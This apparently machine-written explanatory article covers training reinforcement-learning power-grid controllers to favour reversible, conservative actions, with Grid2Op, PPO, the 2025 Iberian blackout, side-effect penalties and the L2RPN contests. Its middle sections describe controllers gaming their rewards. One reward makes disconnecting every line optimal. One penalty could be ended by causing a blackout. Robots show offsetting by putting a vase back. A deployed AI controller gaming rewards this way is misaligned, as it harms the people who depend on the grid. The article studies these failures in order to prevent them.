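# Training AI grid controllers to prefer reversible and conservative actions under uncertainty

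## What does a power grid controller do, and how is one trained?

A power grid controller is a program that reads the state of an electricity network every few minutes and decides whether to switch lines on or off, rearrange the connections inside a substation, or change how much each generator produces. Human operators make these decisions now. Since 2019 researchers, several of them at grid companies, have been training controllers to make or suggest them, mostly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time.

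Operators can undo some of these actions within minutes. Others cut off a town or help start a regional blackout, and the controller must choose without knowing what demand, the weather or the equipment will do next. This is why people are interested in controllers that prefer reversible actions, which operators can undo quickly and cheaply, and conservative ones, which change little or keep a wide margin to the grid's limits. Whether training can produce this preference depends on how a grid works and on exactly what an RL algorithm maximises.

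### How a grid works and how it fails

A transmission grid carries power at 100,000 volts or more from generators to the transformers that feed local networks. The transmission system operator (TSO), RTE in France, runs the grid and must keep it secure. The grid's lines meet at substations, where every line end, generator and load (such as a town's combined consumption) connects to a thick metal conductor called a busbar. Everything connected to the same busbar forms a single electrical node. Substations usually have two or more busbars, so operators can split one node into two.

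Current spreads over all the paths open to it, so nobody can send power along a chosen line. More current takes the paths with low impedance, the alternating-current counterpart of resistance. Suppose 90 megawatts (MW) must travel between two cities over two parallel lines, and the second line has twice the impedance of the first. The first line then carries 60 MW and the second 30. If the first can safely carry 50 MW and the second 80, the first is 10 MW over its limit, even though the two limits add up to 130 MW.

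The limit comes from heat. Heating grows with the square of the current, so 20% more current produces 44% more heat, and a hot line expands and sags. If it sags far enough, electricity can jump from it to the ground. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) names this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Engineers measure the strain as line loading, ρ, which is the flow on a line divided by its thermal limit. Any value above 1 is an overload, and the first line in the example has a ρ of 1.2.

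A line can usually carry an overload for a short time while operators look for a remedy. If they find none, the line fails or protection equipment disconnects it, and its power immediately shifts to the remaining paths. In the example, the second line would then carry all 90 MW, raising its loading from 0.375 to 1.125, and it too would soon fail or be disconnected. When outages spread this way from line to line across a large grid, the result is called a cascade.

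Operators must also keep the voltage at each substation within about 90% to 110% of its nominal value, or the voltage may collapse and black out the system. They must match generation to consumption at every moment. The frequency of the current, 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, drops when generation is too low and rises when it is too high. A deviation of about 2 hertz would probably bring down the entire grid.

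The grid must also meet the N-1 security requirement, which means staying within its limits after the loss of any single component. The two lines above could carry 75 MW together while both work, but this rule limits them to 50 MW because the first line must be able to carry all the power if the second fails.

### What operators can do about an overload

Kelly and colleagues rank the remedies by cost, starting with switching lines, then splitting busbars, changing generation, and finally disconnecting customers. Curtailment and storage are also remedies.

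| Action | What it changes | Rough cost | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line switching | Takes a line out of service or puts it back | Almost nothing | One remote command |
| Busbar splitting | Divides a substation into two nodes, or rejoins them | Almost nothing | Remote commands |
| Redispatch | Makes generators produce more or less than planned | Dearer fuel, payments to producers | Each unit's ramp rate sets the pace; a large cold unit cannot start at once |
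| Curtailment | Caps the output of wind or solar generators | Payments to producers, lost clean energy | Minutes or less |
| Storage | Charges or discharges batteries | Conversion losses | Fast, until the battery is full or empty |
| Load shedding | Cuts off some customers to save the rest of the system | Highest of all | Fast to do, slower to restore |

Line switching and busbar splitting are commonly called "topology actions". The normal layout, with all elements of each substation on the same busbar, is the reference topology. Topology actions reroute power without paying anyone to change plans. A small drawback is that switches wear with use, and Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark built with several TSOs, that engineers still disagree about how often a switch can operate before this happens.

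Control room operators monitor the network around the clock, send switching commands remotely and instruct generators. Much of their work is arranging the grid in advance so that it would survive an unexpected loss and stay secure throughout a planned outage and the evening peak. For decisions about topology, they rely on experience and a mental model of their network, and in quiet conditions they prefer to keep the reference topology.

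They lean on experience because the choices are too many to work through. Take a substation with four lines, two generators and one load. Each of the seven elements can sit on either of two busbars, which gives 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. Half of these mirror the other half. Of the 64 that remain, seven leave a generator or load on a busbar with no line, which cuts it off, so 57 are usable. The general formula, which van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, give in their survey of the field, is

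$$N = 2^{\,n-1} - (2^{\,m} - 1)$$

for a substation with *n* elements, of which *m* are generators, loads or batteries. Each extra line roughly doubles the count, and one large substation can have more than 65,000 arrangements.

A simulated grid of 118 substations, a common test case, offers 72,957 busbar actions. A laptop can simulate about 1,220 uneventful steps a second on a grid of that size, according to release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op* (2026). At that pace, a program would need about a minute to try every action and about fifty days to try every pair of successive actions. Brute force can therefore find a good next move on a test grid, but it cannot plan several moves ahead, and real grids may have thousands of nodes. Conventional optimisation also struggles with large grids because the problem is NP-hard when all topology choices are included, meaning that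 nobody knows a method that solves it efficiently as the grid grows.

Past experience is becoming less useful because wind and solar generation change the pattern of power flows from hour to hour. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that energy consumption in the Netherlands will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable sources falls by about 40%.

### One five-minute step of training

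Trial and error on a live grid is out of the question. Most of the research therefore uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that RTE began and that underlies its competition series, Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). An episode typically covers a period such as a week or a month in steps of five minutes. Grid2Op's documentation describes what happens in each one, which comes down to this:

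1. The controller receives an observation: the loading of every line, the output of every generator, consumption, the current topology, planned maintenance. It does not see future demand or wind.
2. Its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that maps what the controller observes to an action, picks an action. The action may be to do nothing.
3. The simulator loads the next values for consumption and planned generation, and adjusts the generators for any redispatch, curtailment or storage order.
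4. A power-flow solver computes the flow on every line.
5. The simulator disconnects any line that has broken the overload rules and solves the flows again, until no more lines drop out. A chain of severe overloads can thus run its course before the controller gets another turn.
6. The controller receives a reward, a single number, and the next observation.

The mathematical name for this set-up is a Markov decision process. It consists of states *s*, actions *a*, a probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) for each possible next state, and a reward *r*(*s*, *a*); the next state depends only on the present state and action. RL looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

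$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\,\big]$$

Here *r*₀ is the reward at the first step, *r*₁ the reward at the next, and so on up to *T*, the last step of the episode. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over everything random, including demand, faults and the policy's random choices. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward about six hours away counts half as much as one now, and a reward a day away counts about 6% as much.

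The designers choose *r*. In RL2Grid, it is a weighted sum of three terms: a bonus for each step the grid keeps running, a term that rises with spare line capacity and turns negative when lines are overloaded, and a penalty for redispatch and energy losses.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, is the usual way to search for a good policy. Van der Sar and colleagues count it in 11 of the 26 solutions they tabulate, far more than any other method. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps. For each action taken it then estimates the advantage *A*, which is how much better things went than the average from that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable, and actions with a negative one less so. What distinguishes PPO is a brake on each update. If *w* is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average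 of

$$\min\big(w A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" holds *w* inside the stated range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing by raising an action's probability more than 20% in one round. Noisy estimates then do less damage, and training tends to be steadier. The brake applies to changes in the policy, though, and not to changes in the grid: PPO will settle on reckless switching as readily as on careful switching if reckless switching earns more.

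PPO alone performs poorly on large grids. Marchesini and colleagues trained it with 50 topology actions to choose from and a limit of 48 hours of computing. It kept a grid of 14 substations running for 74% of the month on average, but managed only 4% to 7% on grids of 36 and 118 substations. The more successful controllers combine the learned policy with hand-written rules and simulation.

### The simulator's rules, and what it leaves out

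Grid2Op's *Parameters* documentation page lists the default rules. A line may stay above its limit for two steps before the simulator disconnects it. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), which describes the design of one of the competitions, gives this time as about 15 minutes. The simulator immediately disconnects a line that is far above its limit (twice the limit, in the documentation's example). In both cases, the line stays disconnected for ten steps, or 50 minutes. The controller may change one substation and one line per step. By default, it may change the same element again without waiting, but the competitions set a cooldown, typically of three steps.

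The episode ends in "game over" if any load or generator loses its connection, if the grid breaks into separate islands, or if the power-flow equations have no solution. Load shedding, the last resort of a real control room, therefore counts as total failure in most of these experiments, so a controller trained on them never learns when a small deliberate power cut would prevent a large accidental one. Since version 1.11, an option has let the episode continue after the controller disconnects a load or generator, but it is off by default.

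Grid2Op's largest omission is that the environment, not the controller, manages voltage and balances generation with consumption. A controller that does well there has learned to manage only thermal overloads, one of the operator's three constraints. Grid2Op also omits most fast automatic controls. Marchesini and colleagues add that the data are synthetic, that real substations do not allow every element to connect to every busbar, and that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, whereas the simulator lets a line overheat and then disconnects it. The default rules do not require N-1 security, though some competitions approximate it with an opponent that disconnects lines. Grid2Op's disclaimer describes it as a research testbed that has not been tested in production.

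### Why maximising reward does not make a controller careful

An RL controller learns to avoid blackouts only to the extent that they lower its reward. A Grid2Op (2020) tutorial gives the example of a reward based on the spare margin on each line. A disconnected line carries no power, so it has the highest possible margin, and the best policy is to disconnect every line. The game-over rule exists to prevent this.

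Under that rule, a blackout still reduces the controller's return too little to deter some risky actions. Let *g* be the return that a controller gains from a risky action, *p* the extra probability of a blackout, and *C* the return it would lose in a blackout. A controller that maximises expected return takes the risk whenever *g* > *pC*. Suppose it earns one point per step survived and nothing after a game over. With γ = 0.99, its total future return is at most 100 points, so *C* cannot exceed 100. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a blackout then lowers its expected return by at most 0.01 points, and the controller will accept that risk for any saving on redispatch worth more. For the controller to refuse the same risk when the gain is one point, the designers would have to set the loss from a blackout above 10,000 points. Even then, the controller has to learn about that loss from experience, and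 most training batches of a few thousand steps would contain no blackouts.

Actions that cannot be undone raise a similar difficulty. Losing options lowers the return only if it reduces the reward later in the same simulated episode, and that reduction is discounted. Two actions with equal expected return are ranked equally, even if operators could reverse one in five minutes but could not reverse the other for a day.

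## Which grid actions can be undone, and how can reversibility be put into an objective?

To reward a controller for choosing reversible actions, designers first need to know which actions operators can undo. An action counts as reversible if operators can almost certainly restore the earlier state or reach one that is as good. The table lists actions from easiest to hardest to undo and ends with two outcomes that no controller chooses but a bad action can cause. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary between grids.

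| Action or event | How operators undo it | Rough time | What they cannot get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busbar switching | Switch back | Minutes (15 under a three-step competition cooldown) | A little switch life |
| Opening a line | Close it again | The same, but 50 minutes in Grid2Op if an overload tripped the line | A little switch life |
| Redispatch | Ramp the generators back | Minutes to an hour | Payments to producers |
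| Starting or stopping a large thermal unit | Stop or restart it | Hours | Start-up fuel, wear |
| Load shedding | Reconnect the customers | Minutes to hours | The missing supply, worth thousands of euros per megawatt-hour to customers |
| Equipment damage | Repair or replace it | Weeks, or over a year for a large transformer | The equipment |
| Blackout | Restart power plants and rebuild the grid piece by piece | Half a day or more | Supply to everyone, and whatever depended on it |

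A blackout is quicker to recover from than a burnt-out transformer, but it ranks last because the restart can fail and every customer loses power in the meantime.

How easily an action can be undone also depends on its size and the state of the grid. Ramp limits make a large redispatch slower to undo than a small one. A generator that can change its output by 4 MW a minute needs half an hour to reverse a 120 MW change. Operators can reclose a line only if the voltages at its two ends are nearly in phase. Protection equipment blocks the reconnection if flows have shifted too far since operators opened the line, which can happen within hours.

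A grid action can be reversible or conservative without being both. Splitting a busbar can move hundreds of megawatts between lines, which is not conservative, but one command reverses the split. Starting a slow coal unit before the evening peak is conservative because it adds margin, but the start-up fuel cannot be recovered and the unit may have to run for hours.

Doing nothing is sometimes neither reversible nor conservative, though it seems to be both. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, the first line was 20% over its limit. Redispatch that cut the transfer from 90 MW to 75 MW would bring it back to its limit. If the controller does nothing, Grid2Op disconnects that line and then the other, and within about half an hour the cities are cut off from each other. The episode then ends, and the controller can no longer reconnect them.

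### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Europe's largest recent example of a grid reaching an unrecoverable state began with actions that operators could, in principle, reverse. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and about 55 million people lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

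Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Voltage rises near equipment that produces reactive power and falls near equipment that absorbs it. A line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded, so reducing its load tends to raise the voltage. A controller trained only on line loading could therefore push the grid towards this kind of failure while its reward improved.

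In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes, each lasting a few minutes. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, lists what the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, did about it:

- It reconnected ten lines, which spread the flow more thinly.
- It cut exports to France, which reduced flows across Spain.
- It disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power.
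- It switched a direct-current link with France to constant power, so the link went on exporting even after Spanish plants had failed.

The reconnected lines, lower exports and missing reactors all raised the voltage. Red Eléctrica wanted this at the time because the voltage was low during the swings, according to its report, quoted in Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*.

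Bialek and ENTSO-E disagree about how much these measures contributed. Bialek writes that they raised voltages significantly and led to plants tripping. ENTSO-E agrees that they raised the voltage, but says it stayed within the operating range and lists the effect as one of several interacting causes. The timing favours ENTSO-E's reading. The second episode ended about ten minutes before the trouble began, and by Bialek's own account plants were disconnecting while the transmission voltage was still below the Spanish limit of 435 kilovolts. Some of these plants had protection settings stricter than the rules allowed.

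Voltages began to rise at 12:32:00 as large wind and solar plants reduced their output. These plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less of it. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW was lost at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. Each loss removed more absorption and raised the voltage for the remaining plants. By 12:33:24 the system had blacked out, 84 seconds after voltages began to rise and 27 seconds after the Granada trip.

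*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds before the blackout. By then, only automatic devices could have limited the voltage rise. Operators had about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity connected at 12:32 and could not add the rest in time because they switched reactors by hand. They had disconnected some of those idle reactors minutes earlier, during the swings, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

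Disconnecting a reactor would rank near the top of the table because one command reverses it, but on that day the reversal took longer than the time available. A useful measure of reversibility therefore has to compare the time needed to undo an action with the time left before protection equipment acts. A controller that acts every five minutes could have acted at most once during those 84 seconds.

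Load shedding started automatically when the frequency fell. Bialek explains that it made the overvoltage worse because the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power. Blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

Restoring the transmission grid took almost 12 hours in Portugal, until 00:22 the next morning, and about 15½ hours in Spain, until about 04:00. That is more than 600 times as long as the collapse. According to the preliminary chronology by ENTSO-E (2025), Portugal's two plants able to start without outside power succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. Restarts also failed in several Spanish regions, which had to wait for power from their neighbours. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that the regulator warned in October 2026 that the restoration process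 had never been fully tested.

### What is it worth to keep an option open?

A small calculation shows when a cheap, reversible action beats an expensive precaution. Suppose a line may overload this evening. Operators can redispatch now at a cost of 10, which removes the risk. Or they can switch a busbar at a cost of 1 and wait. With probability *p* the overload comes anyway, and they must then redispatch late at a cost of 12. The expected cost of switching is

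$$1 + 12p$$

With *p* = 0.4, this is 5.8, compared with 10 for redispatching now. The difference of 4.2 is the value of keeping the option open, because operators avoid paying for redispatch in six cases out of ten. Switching is better until *p* reaches 0.75.

This assumes that late redispatch always works. If it fails with probability *q* and the failure causes a further loss of 1,000, the expected cost of switching becomes

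$$1 + p\,(12 + 1000q)$$

With *p* = 0.4, that is 5.8 + 400*q*, which exceeds 10 once *q* is above about 1%. If the loss is 10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. The tolerable failure rate also falls as the overload becomes more likely. At *p* = 0.7, switching still looks slightly cheaper, at 9.4 before counting failures, but a failure rate of 0.1% reverses the choice.

Late remedies fail at these rates or higher. On the day of the Iberian blackout, Red Eléctrica ordered one more plant to connect for voltage support, but the plant was not ready in time.

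An ordinary RL controller would choose correctly in this example without a separate reversibility term, provided that late redispatch failed as often in the simulator as in reality. With *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 1%, the large loss occurs about once in 250 decisions to switch and wait. If the simulated generators always carry out late redispatch, *q* is zero and the controller learns to wait whenever *p* is below 0.75. The case for an explicit measure of reversibility is strongest where the simulator omits these failures or training rarely produces them.

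### Requiring a way back

Nobody appears to have trained a grid controller on an explicit measure of reversibility, so applying the following methods to a transmission grid is a proposal. The closest grid work, *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), uses a neural network to predict the risk of overload after each action, then narrows the choice to a few promising actions and adjusts the policy's scores. It performs nearly as well as an exhaustive one-step search on grids of 14 and 36 substations, and clearly better than plain PPO on a grid of 118. The method favors conservative actions, but a low risk of overload after an action does not mean that operators could undo that action.

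The oldest of the general proposals is a constraint. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start from ergodicity, the property that some policy leads from any state to any other. Most RL exploration methods assume it, and physical systems usually lack it, because a crashed helicopter does not fly home. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restrict the controller to policies that preserve a way home with a chosen probability δ:

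$$\text{there is a policy } \pi_r \text{ such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\pi_o}\big[\Pr(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ using } \pi_r)\big] \;\ge\; \delta$$

Here π_o is the policy under test, *s*₀ is the home state, and *S_T* is the state at the random time *T* when someone recalls the system and the return policy π_r takes over. The outer average, over β, covers every way the designers think the system might behave.

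On the two-line grid, home is the state with both lines in service and neither overloaded. A policy of always doing nothing loses both lines after about six steps. If the recall has a 1% chance of coming at each step, the chance that it comes within six steps is about 6%. The policy can therefore get home only about 6% of the time, so any sensible δ rules it out. Catching harmful inaction in this way is a strength of the method.

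Two of Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexamples matter for a grid. They show that safety is a property of whole policies and cannot be determined from a list of safe states or actions. For example, opening a line at 3 a.m. is safe if the policy closes it before the morning peak but unsafe if the policy leaves it open. They also show why the same return policy has to work under every plausible version of the system. If operators do not know which of two breakers has jammed, having a separate remedy for each case is not enough, because they may try the wrong one.

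Moldovan and Abbeel's method is hard to scale to a power grid. Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. Even so, their largest test maps have 50 by 100 squares, far fewer than the possible arrangements of one large substation. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation, but only where each action has one certain result, which isn't the case on a grid with uncertain wind and demand. The home state would also have to become a set of states, such as all those with every line in service and no overload at the current demand, because nobody can return a grid to its 3 a.m. state at 6 p.m.

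A controller can also learn how to undo its actions. In 2017 Eysenbach and colleagues proposed training a task policy together with a reset policy, which earns reward for returning to typical starting states. If the reset policy's estimated chance of success falls too low, it takes over before the risky action happens. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control*, class this with methods that imitate a person who stops a machine at the first sign of danger. On a grid, the reset policy would learn to rejoin split substations and reconnect lines. A fixed rule that restores the reference topology is a simple version of it. But the reset policy's estimates depend on the situations it was trained on. If it had been trained on ordinary overloads, it would have had no basis for lowering its estimate in Spain at 12:32, since no European blackout had happened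 that way before.

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) estimates reversibility from recorded experience alone, by training a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. The system moves between the two states in both directions if the network's accuracy is no better than chance. Near-perfect accuracy means the change is probably one-way, and the controller can then avoid the action that causes it or be penalized for taking it.

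On a grid, this method would confuse the effects of the time of day with those of the controller's actions. The morning rise in demand always precedes the evening peak, so the neural network could order most pairs of moments correctly without using any information about switches. Designers could withhold demand, wind and the time of day from the network, but whether operators can close a line again depends on them. Comparing only moments with similar demand would reduce the problem but leave much less data.

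### Compared with what?

Other proposals subtract a penalty from the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where *d* measures how far the new state is from a baseline state *s′*, and β (here just a number) sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A cooking robot that may never do anything irreversible cannot break eggs, whereas one that pays a penalty will break them for an omelette and still walk around a vase.

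Using the starting state as the baseline, which is the obvious choice, can lead a controller to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and show it in a small simulated restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The customer eating the dish is an irreversible change, so the robot takes it off the belt to avoid the penalty. A grid also changes by itself all day, as demand rises and the wind drops. With midnight as the baseline, the penalty grows through the morning even if the controller does nothing. If the controller can shed load, it can reduce the penalty by cutting off customers until flows return to near their midnight levels.

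The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the grid with a simulated copy in which the controller has never acted. Both have the same sunrise and evening peak, so the controller is not penalized for them. The baseline causes problems when the controller's actions change the outcome. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the copy, so an intact vase is penalized as a difference. The robot therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior they call offsetting.

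The same problem is severe on a stressed grid. Suppose the copy without a controller blacks out on Tuesday. If *d* penalises every difference from the copy, it penalises the controller from then on for keeping the power on, and the controller can end the penalty by causing a blackout. If *d* penalises only lost options, the controller can take irreversible actions for the rest of the week with almost no penalty, because the blacked-out copy has hardly any options left for the controller to lose.

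Krakovna and colleagues recommend the stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, it compares the result of the latest action with the result of doing nothing at that step, starting from the real current state. Some effects take time to appear, so the method runs both branches forward with no further action and compares them at each step. In their tests on small grid-shaped mazes, this baseline avoided both interference and offsetting when combined with either of the measures described below.

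It suits a power grid better than the alternatives, and a simulator can give both branches the same demand and weather. In a control room, both would use the same imperfect forecast. It still has two problems. First, running each branch forward without action treats every temporary measure as permanent. A controller that opens a line at noon and intends to close it at four is penalized for the overload the line would cause at seven if it stayed open. Second, doing nothing is the baseline, so its penalty is always zero, even when it lets the two-line grid collapse. Moldovan and Abbeel's constraint avoids this second problem, but here only the task reward can push the controller to act, and that reward undervalues rare disasters.

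### Measuring the options lost

The simplest measure of distance is whether the controller can still get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N}\big]$$

where *N* is the number of steps to get from *x* to *y* under policy π, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. The unreachability penalty is 1 − *R*(*s*; *s′*). It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the baseline is out of reach, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. On a grid, a controller that had already ruined one transformer would pay nothing extra for ruining the next.

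Relative reachability corrects this by counting how many states have become harder to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

The sum runs over all states, and |𝒮| is their number. Consider a toy grid with four states: normal, one substation split, one town cut off, and total blackout. From normal, the controller can reach each of the others in one five-minute step. Rejoining the substation takes one step, reconnecting the town takes an hour, and recovering from the blackout takes 15½ hours, as in Spain. From the split or the cut-off town, the other abnormal states are reached by way of normal, except that a blackout is always one step away. With γ_r = 0.99 and normal as the baseline, the penalties are:

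| New state | Steps back to normal | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation split | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Town cut off | 12 | 0.11 | 0.057 |
| Blackout | 186 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The formula ranks the outcomes correctly, but the proportions are poor. Blacking out the whole grid scores only 11 times as much as cutting off one town for an hour, because the formula includes recovery times but not the number of customers affected. Changing the weight β cannot fix this, because a weight large enough to raise the penalty for the town's outage to 50 would also add 4.4 to the penalty for every busbar split, which was 1 in the earlier example.

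The penalties also depend on γ_r. If it equals 1, *R* becomes the probability of ever getting back, and since operators eventually recover from all four states, every penalty in the table is zero, including the one for the blackout. A value below 1 penalises slow recovery, but the penalty grows smoothly with recovery time, whereas protection equipment imposes deadlines. For each possible trip or switching action, Albustami and Taha's screening method predicts the voltage at every overvoltage relay and checks whether the available controls can bring it down before the relay disconnects a plant. On four standard test grids and a model with 2,000 nodes, it flagged every event that set off a second trip within the relay's time window. The method involves no learning, but a reachability measure could use the same test by counting a state as reachable only if the controls can reach it before protection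 acts.

Averaging over all states is feasible with four of them and hopeless with a real grid's topologies. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the states with a set ℛ of auxiliary reward functions, meaning goals that the controller is not actually pursuing. Krakovna and colleagues write its measure as

$$d_{AU}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s') - V_r(s)\big|$$

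where *V_r* is the most reward of kind *r* that the controller could still collect from a given state. For a grid, a few dozen goals might do: keep 100 MW spare on the northern corridor, take a certain line out for maintenance tomorrow, supply the hospital district after losing its main transformer. An action that makes many of these harder costs more than one that affects none. Engineers could also choose goals that reflect how many people depend on each part of the grid, which relative reachability in its plain form leaves out.

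The absolute value in the formula is a poor fit for grids. Suppose reconnecting a repaired line raises the spare capacity the controller could secure on a corridor from 40 MW to 60 MW. The measure penalizes this gain of 20 MW as much as a loss of 20 MW, which discourages the controller from reconnecting the line. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers can replace the absolute value with max(*V_r*(*s′*) − *V_r*(*s*), 0), which penalizes only losses. This is the version to try on grids, because operators want as many options as possible before the evening peak.

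## What did the L2RPN competitions test, and what kinds of controller won?

The L2RPN competitions supply most of the evidence on how trained grid controllers behave. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran each one on simulated days or weeks that its designers had never seen. The scores measured whether a controller kept the grid running and what that cost. None measured reversibility, so any caution in the winning controllers came from the need to keep the grid running or from rules their designers wrote.

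### The contests from 2019 to 2023

| Edition | Grid | Actions | Disturbances | Entrants | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations, 20 lines | Topology | Only changing demand and generation | 100 sign-ups | Geirina |
| Spring 2020 (WCCI) | 36 substations, 59 lines | Topology | Planned maintenance | Over 50 active | KAIST |
| Autumn 2020 (NeurIPS), robustness track | Same 36 substations | Topology, redispatch | Maintenance, attacks on lines | Over 300 in both tracks | Baidu, 59.26 |
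| Autumn 2020 (NeurIPS), adaptability track | 118 substations, 186 lines | Topology, redispatch | Maintenance, unfamiliar shares of wind and solar | As above | Baidu, 51.06 |
| 2021 (ICAPS) | 36 substations | Topology, redispatch | Maintenance, attacks on lines | – | A team that built on Baidu's 2020 entry |
| 2022 (WCCI) | 118 substations, 7 batteries | Topology, redispatch, curtailment, storage | Maintenance, attacks on lines | – | enliteAI |
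| 2023, Delft | Same as 2022 | Same as 2022 | Same as 2022 | 90 registrations, 12 teams | BYZ-UCSC, 58.98 |
| 2023, Île-de-France | 118 substations in three zones | Same as 2022, with separate actions in each zone | Maintenance, line failures | – | Artelys had the top score, 64.96 (but see below) |

The first contest was deliberately small. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* that they left out faults and maintenance because a grid of 14 substations could seldom have survived them. Only three entries finished all ten test scenarios, which lasted one to three days. On a batch of month-long scenarios, however, the winning controller failed five times and the runner-up eleven.

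Later editions added difficulties. In autumn 2020, one track had an opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines, and in the other, controllers weren't told the share of renewable generation, which could be from about 10% to 30%. The 2021 edition also scored controllers on whether they raised an alarm before failing. For 2022, the organisers modelled a carbon-neutral 2050, with less than 3% of electricity from fossil fuels.

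Two contests took place in 2023. Delft University of Technology ran one on the 2022 grid, and the runners-up scored 54.44 and 42.44, according to the slides in TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023). The Île-de-France region and RTE ran the other, and accounts differ on who won. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by a consultancy that helped develop the Grid2Op tools, lists the company's own entry first with 64.96, ahead of 64.11 and 60.82. Van der Sar and colleagues name an entry labelled LJN as the winner and place Artelys second. The region was offering the winner up to €500,000 for a research project with RTE, so the award may have depended on more than the leaderboard.

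No edition appears to have been held since. The organisers' list, L2RPN's *Competitions*, ends with 2022, and the May 2025 survey by van der Sar and colleagues describes none after 2023.

### What the score rewards

In 2019 each line earned 1 − ρ² points per step, where ρ is its loading, while it was within its limit, and nothing while it was overloaded. Lowering a line's loading from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore earned 0.17 points, but lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 earned only 0.05. A game over wiped out all the points for that scenario. Although the formula rewarded keeping a margin, switching carried no penalty, so the best strategy was to switch constantly. The organisers later used knowledge of the future, which no entrant had, to work out a near-optimal sequence of actions for each scenario, and these sequences changed the topology every two or three steps. Entrants mostly ignored the extra points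 available from switching and concentrated on avoiding a game over.

From autumn 2020 the score was based on money. Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, list three costs, which add up to

$$C = \sum_{t<\tau} \big(\text{price}_t \times \text{losses}_t + \text{cost of actions}_t\big) + \sum_{t\ge\tau} \text{price}_t \times \text{demand}_t$$

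where τ is the step at which the grid blacks out. If it never does, the second sum is zero. The organisers then converted the cost of each week to a scale from −100 to 100:

- −100 for an immediate blackout
- 0 for the same result as a controller that does nothing
- 80 for keeping the grid running to the end of the week
- 100 for also cutting operating costs by a further 20%

The final score was the average over all the test weeks, of which there were 24 in 2020.

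Negative scores encourage one kind of caution, because they penalise a controller for doing worse than it would have by doing nothing. If doing nothing leads to a blackout at step 20, an entry that causes one at step 16 supplies only four fifths as much energy and scores about −20. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, thought this too harsh for a difference of a few steps.

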